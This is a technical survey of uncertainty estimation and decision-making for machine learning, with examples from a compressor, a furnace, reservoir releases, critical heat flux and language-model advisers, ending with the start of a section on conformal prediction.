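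An accurate flood forecast can arrive too late to be useful. McSpadden (2026), in *Examples of Mission-driven Data Science from Jefferson Lab and ACES*, describes research at Jefferson Lab, a US national physics laboratory in Virginia. For street flooding in nearby Norfolk, an accurate physics-based simulation takes 4.5 to 6 hours to process a 24-hour rainfall event. McSpadden considers this impractical for real-time decisions and proposes faster machine-learning models that also estimate their uncertainty.

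### The Confidence Gate Theorem

Many systems use a simpler rule than the plant's to decide when to abstain. They act on a prediction if its confidence score reaches a cut-off, and otherwise pass the case to a person or use a default. Raising the cut-off should leave a smaller but more accurate set of predictions, and Doku's theorem gives the exact conditions under which it does.

Selective accuracy is the share of correct predictions among the cases whose scores reach the cut-off. An inversion zone is a band of scores in which predictions are correct more often than they are above the band. By the theorem, raising the cut-off never lowers selective accuracy if and only if there are no inversion zones.

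The accuracy above the bottom of a band of scores is a weighted average of the accuracy inside the band and the accuracy above it. Raising the cut-off past the band therefore lowers selective accuracy when the cases inside the band are more accurate than those above it. For example, if 90 of 100 cases in the band are correct and 80 of 100 cases above it are correct, selective accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. To prevent such falls, it is sufficient but not necessary that a case with a higher score always has at least as high a chance of being correct.

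Doku concedes that these conditions "essentially require that confidence means what it should". An engineer can use them as a check before deployment by sorting held-out cases into bands by confidence score and seeing whether any lower band performs better than those above it.

Doku explains inversions by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Structural uncertainty comes from having too few observations, as with a new customer or a rare diagnosis. Contextual uncertainty comes from something missing from the inputs, such as a change in people's tastes since the data were collected. A score based on the number of past observations should track structural uncertainty but may be useless for contextual uncertainty.

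Doku tested this by predicting ratings in MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings, and dropping the least confident predictions. For new users, the confidence score was the number of ratings each film already had, and dropping 25% of the predictions steadily cut the root-mean-square error from 1.057 to 1.012. For new films, the score was the number of ratings from each user, and the error barely moved, from 1.068 to 1.062.

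The results were different when the model trained on earlier ratings and predicted later ones:

| Confidence score | Error with no abstention | Error after dropping 10% | Error after dropping 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| How recent the ratings are | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

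When the number of past ratings was the confidence score, abstaining on a quarter of the cases gave worse results than never abstaining. That score was highest for users and films with long histories, but some of those histories were out of date. Disagreement among five separately trained models worked best, although at one point abstaining on more cases made the results slightly worse.

Re-estimating the cut-offs on recent ratings did not help. At 15% abstention, the average error was 1.032 with the updates and 1.028 without them. According to Doku, the score ranked the cases wrongly, so moving the cut-off could not recover the missing information. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, likewise finds that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

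Another approach is to train a second model to recognise the cases that the first will get badly wrong. On MovieLens, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) for such a model fell from about 0.71 on the training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on new data. The errors that counted as exceptional in the training data did not predict those in the new data well.

The theorem's clinical test used 10,000 hospital stays from the MIMIC-IV database. A model assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways and was correct in 34.8% of cases. Accuracy rose with every increase in the cut-off, reaching 86.4% for the most confident 8% of cases and 98.6% for the most confident 0.9%. The gate worked as intended, but at the strictest setting staff would have to handle more than 99% of the cases.

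Doku also reports that sessions with higher confidence led to more purchases in three sets of online shopping and advertising data. These results are weaker evidence. In at least one set, the confidence score was the model's predicted chance of a purchase, so the result shows that the model can rank buyers, not that abstention avoids mistakes. One of the sets does show the value of the check, however. Under a hand-made score, the purchase rate was 9.31% in the lowest tier and 6.92% in the middle one, and a trained model removed the inversion.

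The theorem is secure, but the explanation based on two types of uncertainty is less so. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for failure under contextual drift comes mainly from the MovieLens test and that nobody has tried the method in a live system. The differences in error were also small, and none of the data came from machinery.

Like ordinary accuracy, selective accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose that in 1,000 hours, the compressor model orders ten needless shutdowns and misses the only failure, at a total cost of $10.5 million. The plant then has the model abstain in the 100 hours with the lowest confidence, which include all ten needless shutdowns but not the missed failure. Accuracy in the remaining hours rises from 98.9% to 99.9%, but the total cost doesn't change, because the 100 inspections cost the same $500,000 that the plant saves on shutdowns and the missed failure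 still costs $10 million.

### Choosing when the probabilities are doubtful

The plant's thresholds all depend on p, and the operators may have little confidence in its value. Other decision criteria rely on probabilities less or not at all. One is minimax regret, and another is a worst-case rule that selects the action with the smallest maximum loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

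The table compares the criteria for p = 0.01%, with the perfect inspection available and CVaR set to the worst 5% of outcomes.

| | Loss if sound | Loss if about to fail | Expected loss | CVaR | Largest regret | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | $0 | $10 million | $1,000 | $20,000 | $9.95 million | $10 million |
| Inspect | $5,000 | $55,000 | $5,005 | $5,100 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
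| Shut down | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Preferred action** | | | Keep running | Inspect | Inspect | Shut down |

The CVaR of $20,000 is the average cost per hour over the worst 5% of hours. In 100,000 hours of running, 10 end in failure on average, at a total cost of $100 million. The worst 5% are 5,000 hours that include all 10 failures, and $100 million divided by 5,000 is $20,000.

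The case for minimising expected loss is that a doubtful probability is still evidence. If the operators think 0.2% and 1% are equally likely to be right, they can use the average, 0.6%, because expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. Over thousands of similar decisions, this gives the lowest total loss as long as the averages are right. If the model is overconfident, the averages will be wrong, and the rule does not correct for this.

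Minimax regret suits a new compressor with no failure records, whose operators will have to answer for a needless shutdown as well as a breakdown. Inspection limits their regret to $5,000 in either state. But the rule doesn't use the probability of failure, even when there is good evidence for it. Inspecting every hour for a year would cost $43.8 million, while running without inspections would cost an expected $876,000 if the true chance of failure were 0.001% an hour. The rule's choice also depends on which options are available, and without the inspection it would select a shutdown.

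A worst-case rule makes most sense when the worst outcome would kill people or bankrupt the company, because no later savings could make up for it. For the compressor, however, the rule means shutting down at any probability above zero, so the machine would never run. It even rules out the inspection, because paying the inspector and then shutting down would cost $5,000 more than shutting down at once.

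Constant shutdowns can be dangerous as well as costly. Suppose the compressor also cools another unit, and stopping it could, very rarely, start a $20 million fire. Once this outcome is added to the table, the largest loss from a shutdown exceeds the largest loss from running. Under the worst-case rule, running is now the better choice, however likely the compressor is to fail. When a rule ignores probabilities, one remote possibility can reverse the decision, so the quality of the decision depends on how well the possible outcomes have been listed.

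A less extreme version takes the worst case only over the probabilities the operators consider plausible. If they are sure only that p lies between 0.1% and 2%, the highest expected loss is $200,000 for running, $50,000 for a shutdown and $6,000 for an inspection. This uses what they know without relying on a single value of p.

CVaR is a different kind of compromise that gives extra weight to failures but still lets the compressor run if they are rare enough. Without an inspection, the shutdown threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.025%. If the chosen share is 100% of outcomes, CVaR equals the expected loss, and as the share shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case. Choosing 5% is a judgement about how much risk to bear. CVaR also depends on the probabilities of rare events, which are usually the hardest to estimate, so it protects the plant better against bad luck than against errors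 in the model.

The choice of criterion matters less if a cheap and reliable inspection is available. For any probability between about 0.05% and 4.5%, inspecting is the best option under expected loss, minimax regret and CVaR, but not under the worst-case rule. A plant unsure which criterion to adopt may gain more from a better inspection than from deciding between the criteria.

### Reservoir releases at Lake Mendocino

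Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California that holds back floods and stores water for dry months, shows how a rigid precaution can do harm. Releasing water early is like shutting down the compressor, because both give up something valuable to prevent a disaster that may not come. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Record heat, melting snow* (2026), federal rules forced the US Army Corps of Engineers to make room for winter floods that never arrived, and the lake dried to a mud puddle during the 2012–16 drought. CBS News' *Lake Mendocino reservoir at capacity; will use new water release guidelines* describes a winter when heavy rain stopped after December but the releases continued until May.

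Delaney, Hartman and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multipurpose Reservoir*, tested a rule that uses probabilities to set reservoir releases. A forecasting centre produces 61 possible sequences of river flow for the next 15 days. A model simulates the reservoir under each one and calculates the risk that storage will pass a critical level. If 6 of the 61 simulations passed it, the risk would be about 10%. The rule then sets releases to keep the risk within an agreed tolerance.

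In simulations of 1985 to 2010, this rule raised median storage at the end of the flood season by 33% without markedly changing how often places downstream flooded. The tolerance serves the same purpose as the plant's threshold, but the agencies agree on it as a limit on risk instead of calculating it as a ratio of costs.

The operators then used the forecasts on the real reservoir. The Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E, 2020) at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography reports that the plan for the 2019 and 2020 water years, which start in October, combined the old rules with the 15-day probabilistic forecasts. In the 2020 water year, rain and snow were only 38% of average, but CW3E found that storage was about 20% higher than in a model of the reservoir without forecasts. Although this comparison relies on a simulation, the forecasts clearly changed how much water the operators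 kept.

Operators can also use forecasts to decide when to release water. Talbot and Yeates (2026), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, report that operators emptied flood space in response to forecasts on five occasions in the 2025 water year. Releasing the extra water takes two days, and the water takes another one to three days to pass the flood-prone town of Guerneville, so the forecasts must be reliable three to five days ahead. Forecasts of heavy rain are less reliable in the central and southeastern United States, so the same approach may be less useful there.

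Talbot and Yeates estimate that the extra water from Lake Mendocino and two other reservoirs is worth $124.8 million, compared with $93.4 million spent on research and development. By that estimate, the information has already paid for itself. However, the estimate covers only water supply and comes from the agency that runs the programme.

The case is limited as evidence for machine learning because the river forecasts come from conventional weather and hydrological models. The Corps' new operating manual for the lake, approved in October 2025, also may not use probabilities. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a page by RRFC, a local water district, says the draft assessment for the manual relies on a five-day deterministic forecast, which is a point prediction. The operations of 2019 and 2020 are therefore the better evidence that a probabilistic forecast changed an action.

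NASA (2026) reports that dam operators at Tacoma Power, a utility in Washington state, also use machine-learning forecasts, alongside stream gauges, snow stations and their own judgement. Jefferson Lab's work with the city of Virginia Beach is at an earlier stage. The city wants forecasts of a creek's water level 72 hours ahead, so that it can close streets and have the three days it needs to drain its stormwater storage.

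Hasan, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Forecasting Coastal Water Level in Virginia Beach*, trained models to predict a range of possible water levels. With past measurements alone, the models did badly above two feet, where the creek's "minor" flood stage begins and the city most needs a warning. Adding wind data for the time being forecast raised R², the share of variation explained, from 0.06 to 0.73 for May 2022, when the area flooded. But those wind data were measured afterwards, and a live system would have to use wind forecasts, so it would probably do worse. Hasan and colleagues described the live dashboard as still planned, and McSpadden gives no instance of the city closing a street or draining its storage because of the model.

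## How models estimate their own uncertainty

The compressor and reservoir rules both require a probability, but an ordinary neural network trained to predict a quantity outputs only a point prediction.

Suppose a network predicts that a steel tube in a furnace will reach 600 °C in ten minutes, and the tube weakens above 650 °C. Each of the main methods for estimating the uncertainty of this prediction can give a narrow margin of error even when the prediction is badly wrong.

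### Networks that output a mean and a variance

The smallest change is to give the network a second output. From the same inputs, such as burner settings and recent temperatures, it computes both a mean μ and a variance σ². During training, the loss for each recorded temperature y is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

A larger variance shrinks the first term of the loss but raises the second. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error under similar conditions, so the network learns to predict a larger σ where the records scatter more. If the errors follow a normal distribution, μ and σ are enough to calculate the chance of exceeding 650 °C.

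However, the network can't distinguish noise from errors in its own predictions. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 3 °C and the predicted mean is off by 4 °C, the network learns a standard deviation of 5 °C, because 3² + 4² = 5². The margin is about the right size, but part of it comes from an error that a better model would remove. The variance is also a learned output, so it can be wrong wherever the training data has no records.

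### Quantile regression

Quantile regression does not assume a bell shape. The network outputs chosen quantiles, such as the temperatures that 5% and 95% of outcomes should fall below. For a quantile τ and an output q, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

When τ is 0.95, each degree of underprediction adds 19 times as much to the loss as a degree of overprediction. Training therefore raises q until only about one record in 20 lies above it. The result might be a range from 592 to 615 °C around a median of 600 °C. A single variance could not show that the temperature is more likely to be far above the median than far below it.

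The method is weakest in the tails, which safety decisions often depend on. If the operators will accept only a 0.5% chance of exceeding the limit, they need the 99.5% quantile. Only about five of 1,000 records lie above it, and those five have to represent every operating condition. Separately trained quantiles can also be inconsistent, with the 95% quantile below the 90% one. Like a variance output, a quantile does not show when the furnace has entered a state the records do not cover.

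### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process consults the training records each time it makes a prediction. Its designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that states how closely the temperatures under two conditions x and x′ should vary together. For a new condition x*, the model computes

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

Here y lists the recorded temperatures, K holds the kernel values for every pair of records, k* holds those between x* and each record, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The predictive variance is the variance the designer assumed before seeing any data, minus the amount explained by the records.

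Suppose the assumed standard deviation of the temperature is 10 °C, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 °C, and there is only one record. Under the recorded condition, the variance is 100 − 100²/116, or about 14, so the standard deviation is 3.7 °C. Under a condition whose temperature has a correlation of 0.5 with that of the recorded condition, the standard deviation is 8.9 °C, and under an unrelated condition it is the full 10 °C. These figures are for the underlying temperature, and a new sensor reading would add its own noise.

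*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) credits Gaussian processes with handling both kinds of uncertainty well and with widening their error margins far from the data. Engineers have used them since the early 2000s as fast substitutes for slow simulations. They mostly use the model's predicted variance to choose which simulation to run next and, according to Nemani and colleagues, make little effort to check whether the finished model's variances are right.

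Such a check matters because the recorded temperatures y do not appear in the variance formula. Even if nearby records were erratic, the variance would stay the same until someone refitted the kernel. In the example, no condition, however unusual, could get a standard deviation above 10 °C. The method also needs a lot of computation for large data sets, because the work of fitting it grows with the cube of the number of records, so doubling the records takes about eight times the computation.

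### Bayesian neural networks and dropout

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The designer specifies a prior distribution, and training updates it to a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. To make a prediction, a program draws many sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network with each set and combines the results.

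Nemani and colleagues use a two-input linear model to show what this adds. Suppose the posterior standard deviations of its two weights are 0.1 and 0.2, and that their errors are independent. The uncertainty about the weights then contributes a variance of

0.1²x₁² + 0.2²x₂²

This is 2 for inputs of 10 and 5, and 50 for inputs of 50 and 25. Adding the noise variance of 16 gives totals of 18 and 66, so the margin widens as the inputs grow even though the noise variance stays the same.

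Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest by simulating a path through the possible weights that spends more time where the posterior is higher. With enough steps its samples are practically exact, but it is too slow for most large networks. Variational inference instead fits a simpler distribution, often an independent normal distribution for each weight. Monte Carlo dropout is simpler still. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, using the spread of predictions over perhaps 50 passes as the uncertainty. That spread depends partly on the share of units switched off, which the designer chooses.

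Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* that variational inference often describes only one of the many sets of weights that fit the data well. They also consider the choice of prior quite arbitrary in large networks, since an engineer's knowledge of furnaces, for example, doesn't help in choosing a prior for individual weights.

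Approximations can still work well. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, trained small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points and measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The gap was 0.066 for a single network. It was 0.032 for both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is nearly exact, and variational inference, an approximation that takes less compute. They warn that these two methods could differ substantially on harder problems.

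### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, so disagreement is a warning that the data leave the answer open and that each prediction depends partly on these random differences.

If each member outputs a mean and a variance, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the means, and

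total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first term is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and the second of epistemic uncertainty. The table applies the formula to five members' predictions of the tube's temperature, each with a standard deviation of 4 °C.

| | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means (°C) | 598, 599, 600, 601, 602 | 560, 580, 600, 620, 640 |
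| Ensemble mean (°C) | 600 | 600 |
| Average of the variances | 16 | 16 |
| Variance of the means | 2 | 800 |
| Total variance | 18 | 816 |
| Total standard deviation (°C) | 4.2 | 28.6 |

An operator who saw only the mean would treat the two states alike, even though the 650 °C limit is almost 12 standard deviations from the mean in the familiar state and only 1.75 in the unfamiliar one. If the total error is normally distributed, the chance of passing the limit is negligible in the familiar state and about 4% in the unfamiliar one.

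The 4% depends heavily on that assumption. Another way to combine the members is to average their five separate bell curves. Only the member that predicts 640 °C then gives any real chance of exceeding the limit, about 0.6%, and the average over all five is 0.12%. If the operators shut the furnace down at a probability of 0.5%, as with the compressor, they would stop it under the first calculation and keep it running under the second. The second calculation assumes that the true temperature is close to one of the five predictions, which is hard to defend when the predictions are 20 °C apart, so the wider distribution is the safer choice here.

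Five members are also too few to measure the disagreement precisely. If the predictions of all the networks that training could have produced follow a normal distribution, these five are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from about 19 to 91 °C. An estimate this imprecise is good enough for an alarm that flags unfamiliar states, but it is a poor basis for comparing a probability with a threshold of 0.5%.

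The members of an ensemble can also settle on similar answers, which makes the ensemble understate its uncertainty. Repulsive ensembles counter this by penalizing similarity between members during training. In the crescents test by Haußmann and colleagues, the penalty reduced the calibration gap from 0.052 to 0.041, but the results varied so much between runs that the improvement may be due to chance.

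### Errors that all the members share

Disagreement between ensemble members reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose the thermocouple that supplied the training temperatures read 40 °C too low. All five networks learn the same bias, so in the familiar state their predictions cluster around 600 °C with a total standard deviation of 4.2 °C, while the tube is at about 640 °C. The true chance of passing 650 °C is then about 0.9%, which is above the shutdown threshold, but the ensemble's estimate is practically zero.

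The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer when their training data omits relevant physics. If every training record comes from a clean tube, all the members may extend the same smooth trend to a tube with scale inside, which transfers heat less well. Training 50 networks instead of five would make the average prediction more stable but would not correct this shared error.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the problem on an artificial curve that was wavy with almost no noise on the left and simple but noisy on the right. On the left, the members of an ensemble all smoothed out the waves in much the same way. They therefore disagreed little, and the ensemble estimated high noise, even though the data there had little noise and the ensemble was making a large error that more knowledge would have removed.

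They then trained 200 networks, using 20 freshly generated data sets and 10 random starts for each. The predictions varied more across these networks than across an ordinary ensemble of ten, because those ten were all trained on the same data set. Their disagreement reflected the randomness of training but not how much the predictions would have changed with different training data.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that ensembles measure only the randomness of training but think this matters less. They retrained networks on randomly reweighted copies of the data, which imitates collecting the data again, and split the disagreement between the networks into a part due to the data and a part due to the random starts. In their classification tasks, the random starts accounted for most of the disagreement, which would explain why ensembles do well in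 practice.

The two results are compatible because one concerns a regression problem designed to be difficult and the other a set of classification tasks. However, the theory that Jain and Bates rely on assumes that the network can represent the true relationship, which excludes the scaled tube. Neither reweighting the records nor restarting the training would reveal a faulty thermocouple.

Jiménez and colleagues advise engineers in safety-critical fields to treat an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and to check separately for bias, using held-out data or expert knowledge. For the furnace, the held-out temperatures must come from a different thermocouple. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, similarly object that physics researchers often report an ensemble's variance as "the uncertainty" without showing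 that it covers the true value at any stated rate.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

If the formula's two terms really were aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, operators could use them to decide what to do next. In the unfamiliar state, disagreement makes up 800 of the 816 units of variance, so collecting more records should help. If the 800 were noise, more records would not help and the plant would need a larger safety margin. Nemani and colleagues recommend the split for this purpose, but concede that a clean separation may be possible only when the sources of uncertainty do not interact in complicated ways.

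Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated in practice. They trained 19 methods to recognise images and, for the 12 that can give both estimates, compared the two across images. On the large ImageNet collection, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the images in the same order, was at least 0.78 for every method, so the two estimates were largely measuring the same thing. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

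Noise also affects the epistemic term, even in simple cases, because the weights are estimated from noisy records and noisier records leave them less certain. For example, suppose an engineer estimates a steady temperature by averaging ten readings. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 °C, the noise variance is 16 and the variance of the average, which is the epistemic part, is 1.6. If the noise doubles to 8 °C, both variances quadruple, to 64 and 6.4. Nemani and colleagues write that the noise in their linear example has nothing to do with the epistemic part, but that holds only if the posterior is taken as given.

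Other papers report similar failures. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) finds that two common methods do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and warns against using the separated estimates in a high-stakes setting without testing them thoroughly there. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites evidence that estimates designed to measure noise are about as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs as estimates designed to detect them, and concludes that an exact split is impossible.

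Researchers agree less about what should replace the split. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* measures uncertainty by the decision-maker's expected loss and defines the reducible part as the amount that loss is expected to fall once specified new data arrive. Under this definition, a model's uncertainty describes its own beliefs, and checking those beliefs against reality is a separate task. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues against this separation and includes the comparison with reality in the risk itself, as a bias term alongside the variance.

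The dispute hardly matters for the shutdown decision, which depends only on the total chance of passing 650 °C, but it does matter when the plant decides whether to pay for more records or a better sensor. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using a different method to estimate each kind of uncertainty, and the estimates from one such pair of methods had a rank correlation of only 0.15. An engineer can also test whether more records would help by retraining with additional records from the state in question and checking whether the total error on fresh measurements falls.

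### Tests on critical heat flux

Nuclear engineers have compared several of these methods on critical heat flux, a problem with safety limits. Critical heat flux is the rate of heating at which boiling water suddenly stops cooling a hot surface well. In one form, called dryout, the film of liquid on the surface disappears. Fuel in a reactor can then overheat, lose its protective cladding and possibly melt.

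The standard data set, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, contains 24,579 measurements from 60 sources over the past 70 years. Engineers have traditionally relied on fitted formulas and look-up tables. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) reports that the root-mean-square percentage error on these data is 66% for one such formula, the Biasi correlation, and 36% for the most widely used table. Machine-learning models by Grosfilley and colleagues had an error of 12%.

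*Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared deep ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and deep Gaussian processes, which stack several Gaussian processes in layers. It used only dryout cases within the range where the traditional formulas are valid. In the hybrid models, a formula estimates the critical heat flux and the machine-learning model predicts the formula's error.

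A hybrid of the Biasi correlation and a deep ensemble did best overall, with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 6.9% for the correlation alone. The Bayesian networks were slightly less accurate, and their uncertainty estimates were larger but better calibrated. Furlong and colleagues checked calibration by dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation. If the predicted standard deviations are right, the results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The deep Gaussian processes did worse by most measures.

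A reactor designer could reasonably prefer the Bayesian network, because a slightly larger error with a reliable margin is easier to allow for than a smaller error with an unreliable one. But the formula may matter more than the choice of method, since every hybrid outperformed its purely data-driven counterpart. Furlong and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a network trained on nine measurements had an error of 48%, while hybrids trained on the same nine had errors below 6.4%.

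Cazzola and colleagues argue that previous work on critical heat flux concentrated on epistemic uncertainty and neglected the physical variability of boiling, which differs between regimes. They compared networks that output a mean and variance, Bayesian versions of these, and "quality-driven" networks, which are trained to output narrow intervals that still contain enough of the recorded values. They also tested conformal prediction, which adjusts a trained model's margins to reach a stated coverage. Conformal prediction gave rigorous calibration, while the networks that learned their uncertainty during training adapted their margins better to the different regimes.

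Neither study shows how these methods would perform in a reactor, because the measurements come from single, uniformly heated tubes and reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods. A formula or network that is well calibrated for tubes could still have the same large error on every bundle, and more tube measurements would not reveal that error.

### Computing time

The compressor's operators needed a new estimate once an hour, which left time for any of these methods. A controller that adjusts a fuel valve 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each cycle, including the time to read the sensors and send the command.

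Suppose a control cycle lasts 10 milliseconds and one pass through a network takes 3. A network that outputs a mean and variance, or several quantiles, still needs only one pass. An ensemble of five takes 15 milliseconds if its members run one after another, which is too slow, but it can finish within the cycle if they run on five processors at once. Fifty dropout passes, or fifty draws from a Bayesian network, take 150 milliseconds in sequence, or 15 control cycles.

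A Gaussian process does most of its computation in advance, but calculating the variance of each new prediction still takes a number of multiplications that grows with the square of the number of records. Cazzola and colleagues kept 22,872 measurements after cleaning the critical heat flux data, so each variance would take more than 500 million multiplications. Approximations that summarise the records with a few hundred representative points are much faster, but they can lose detail.

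A similar problem arises in simulation codes, which may call a model many times within one calculation. *Native Fortran Implementation of TensorFlow-Trained Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to run ordinary and Bayesian networks for critical heat flux inside CTF, a reactor cooling code, using its own programming language. The ordinary network had an average error of 2.2% and the Bayesian one 3.1%, and more complex networks took longer per prediction.

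Several methods estimate uncertainty with less computation. A shallow ensemble shares most of one network and splits into separate members only at the output, though members that share more of the network can also make more of the same errors. Evidential deep learning trains one network to output both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. But Haußmann and colleagues note that its epistemic estimate may not vanish even with unlimited data, so it may not actually measure epistemic uncertainty.

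Another option is to update the prediction every cycle and the uncertainty less often. This works while conditions change slowly. But if coolant flow suddenly fails, the furnace can enter an unfamiliar state between updates, and the controller would use a margin of 4 °C instead of the necessary 29 °C for up to 15 cycles. The designer also has to plan for the longest calculation time, because a calculation that averages 8 milliseconds can sometimes take 12.

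### Language models as advisers

A language model is too slow for most control loops, but it can advise the people who supervise them. For example, an operator might give the model the furnace's alarm log and ask whether a relief valve is stuck. There are three common ways to get a confidence figure for the model's answer.

The most direct method is to read the probabilities a language model computes for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the operator asks a yes-or-no question, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9. Longer answers are harder to score. If each of the ten tokens in a diagnosis has a probability of 0.9, multiplying them gives the whole sentence a probability of only 0.35, even though much of the remaining probability may belong to other wordings of the same diagnosis. Token probabilities also start out as predictions of how a text will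 continue. Later training to produce answers that people prefer can change them so that they don't match how often the answers are true.

A second way is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many answers agree in meaning. This solves the wording problem and needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many answers to establish high confidence. If all 20 answers are "the valve is stuck", the chance that the next one will differ could still be up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 0.5%, the operator would need about 600 unanimous answers.

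Even then, the operator would know only that the model's answers are consistent. All 600 come from the same weights and the same log, so they have more in common than answers from the members of a deep ensemble do. If the log omits a sensor fault, or the model learned a wrong rule about relief valves, every answer can be wrong in the same way.

The third way is to ask the model how confident it is. A reply of "90%" is easy to understand, but the model generates it as text, like the rest of the answer. Nothing in that process makes the number match the token probabilities or the rate of agreement, so the three measures can differ widely for the same question.

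None of the three reliably shows why the model is uncertain. The operator wants to know because someone should inspect the valve if the log is ambiguous, but consult the manual if the model lacks knowledge of this type of valve. The 2025 paper on language-model agents extends the dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to these systems and concludes that the two cannot be separated exactly, which also applies here.

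A plant can still test whether the model's stated confidence is accurate. It can collect past cases whose causes are known, give them to the model with the instructions operators will use, and check how often the answers at each confidence level are right. Suppose 200 answers had a stated confidence of 90% and 150 of them were right. The operators should then read "90%" as about 75%, give or take roughly six points. The correction holds only for that model, those instructions and that kind of question, so the plant has to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

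## Prediction sets and error limits with statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction uses any model's errors on past cases to turn each new prediction into a prediction set, which is a range of values or a group of labels that contains the true outcome with a stated probability. That probability holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces large sets. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to work that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began in the late 1990s.

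### Split conformal prediction

The most common version has four steps. The user first chooses α, the share of misses to accept.

1. Hold out n cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Score the model's error on each case, for example by the absolute difference between the predicted and true values.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
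4. Widen each new prediction by that score in both directions.

Suppose the furnace operators hold out 99 temperature records and accept a miss rate of 10%. Since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, they take the 90th smallest prediction error on those records. If that error is 12 °C, a prediction of 600 °C becomes a range from 588 to 612 °C. Such a range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true temperature.

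The guarantee assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have arrived in is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. Changes in operating conditions or control actions that alter later data can violate this assumption.

The proof ranks all 100 errors, the 99 known ones and the unknown new one, from smallest to largest. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The range contains the true temperature exactly when the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100. Because the proof uses only ranks, it does not depend on how the network works or on the shape of its error distribution.

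Stricter levels need more records. At α = 0.001 with fewer than 999 records, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so only an unlimited range carries the guarantee. With exactly 999 records, the margin equals the largest error among them, so one faulty reading could determine it.

The stated probability is also an average over the possible sets of held-out records. With 999 records and α = 0.001, there is about a 14% chance that the true miss rate for the operators' particular margin is more than double the target. With 9,999 records, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

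The operators can choose a score that suits the decision. If only overheating matters, they can score each record by the true temperature minus the predicted one, which gives only an upper limit. For a model that outputs labels, a common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. If the cutoff score is 0.8, the prediction set contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

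The absolute error gives the same 12 °C margin in every furnace state. Dividing each error by the model's predicted standard deviation lets the margin vary between states. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, the deep ensemble's margin is about 8 °C in the familiar state and 57 °C in the unfamiliar one. This helps only if the predicted standard deviations are informative. Zhao, Jiang and Qi tested conformal methods on inventory problems in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) and concluded that such scaling can be counterproductive when the model of the errors adds noise.

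### Coverage in the dangerous cases

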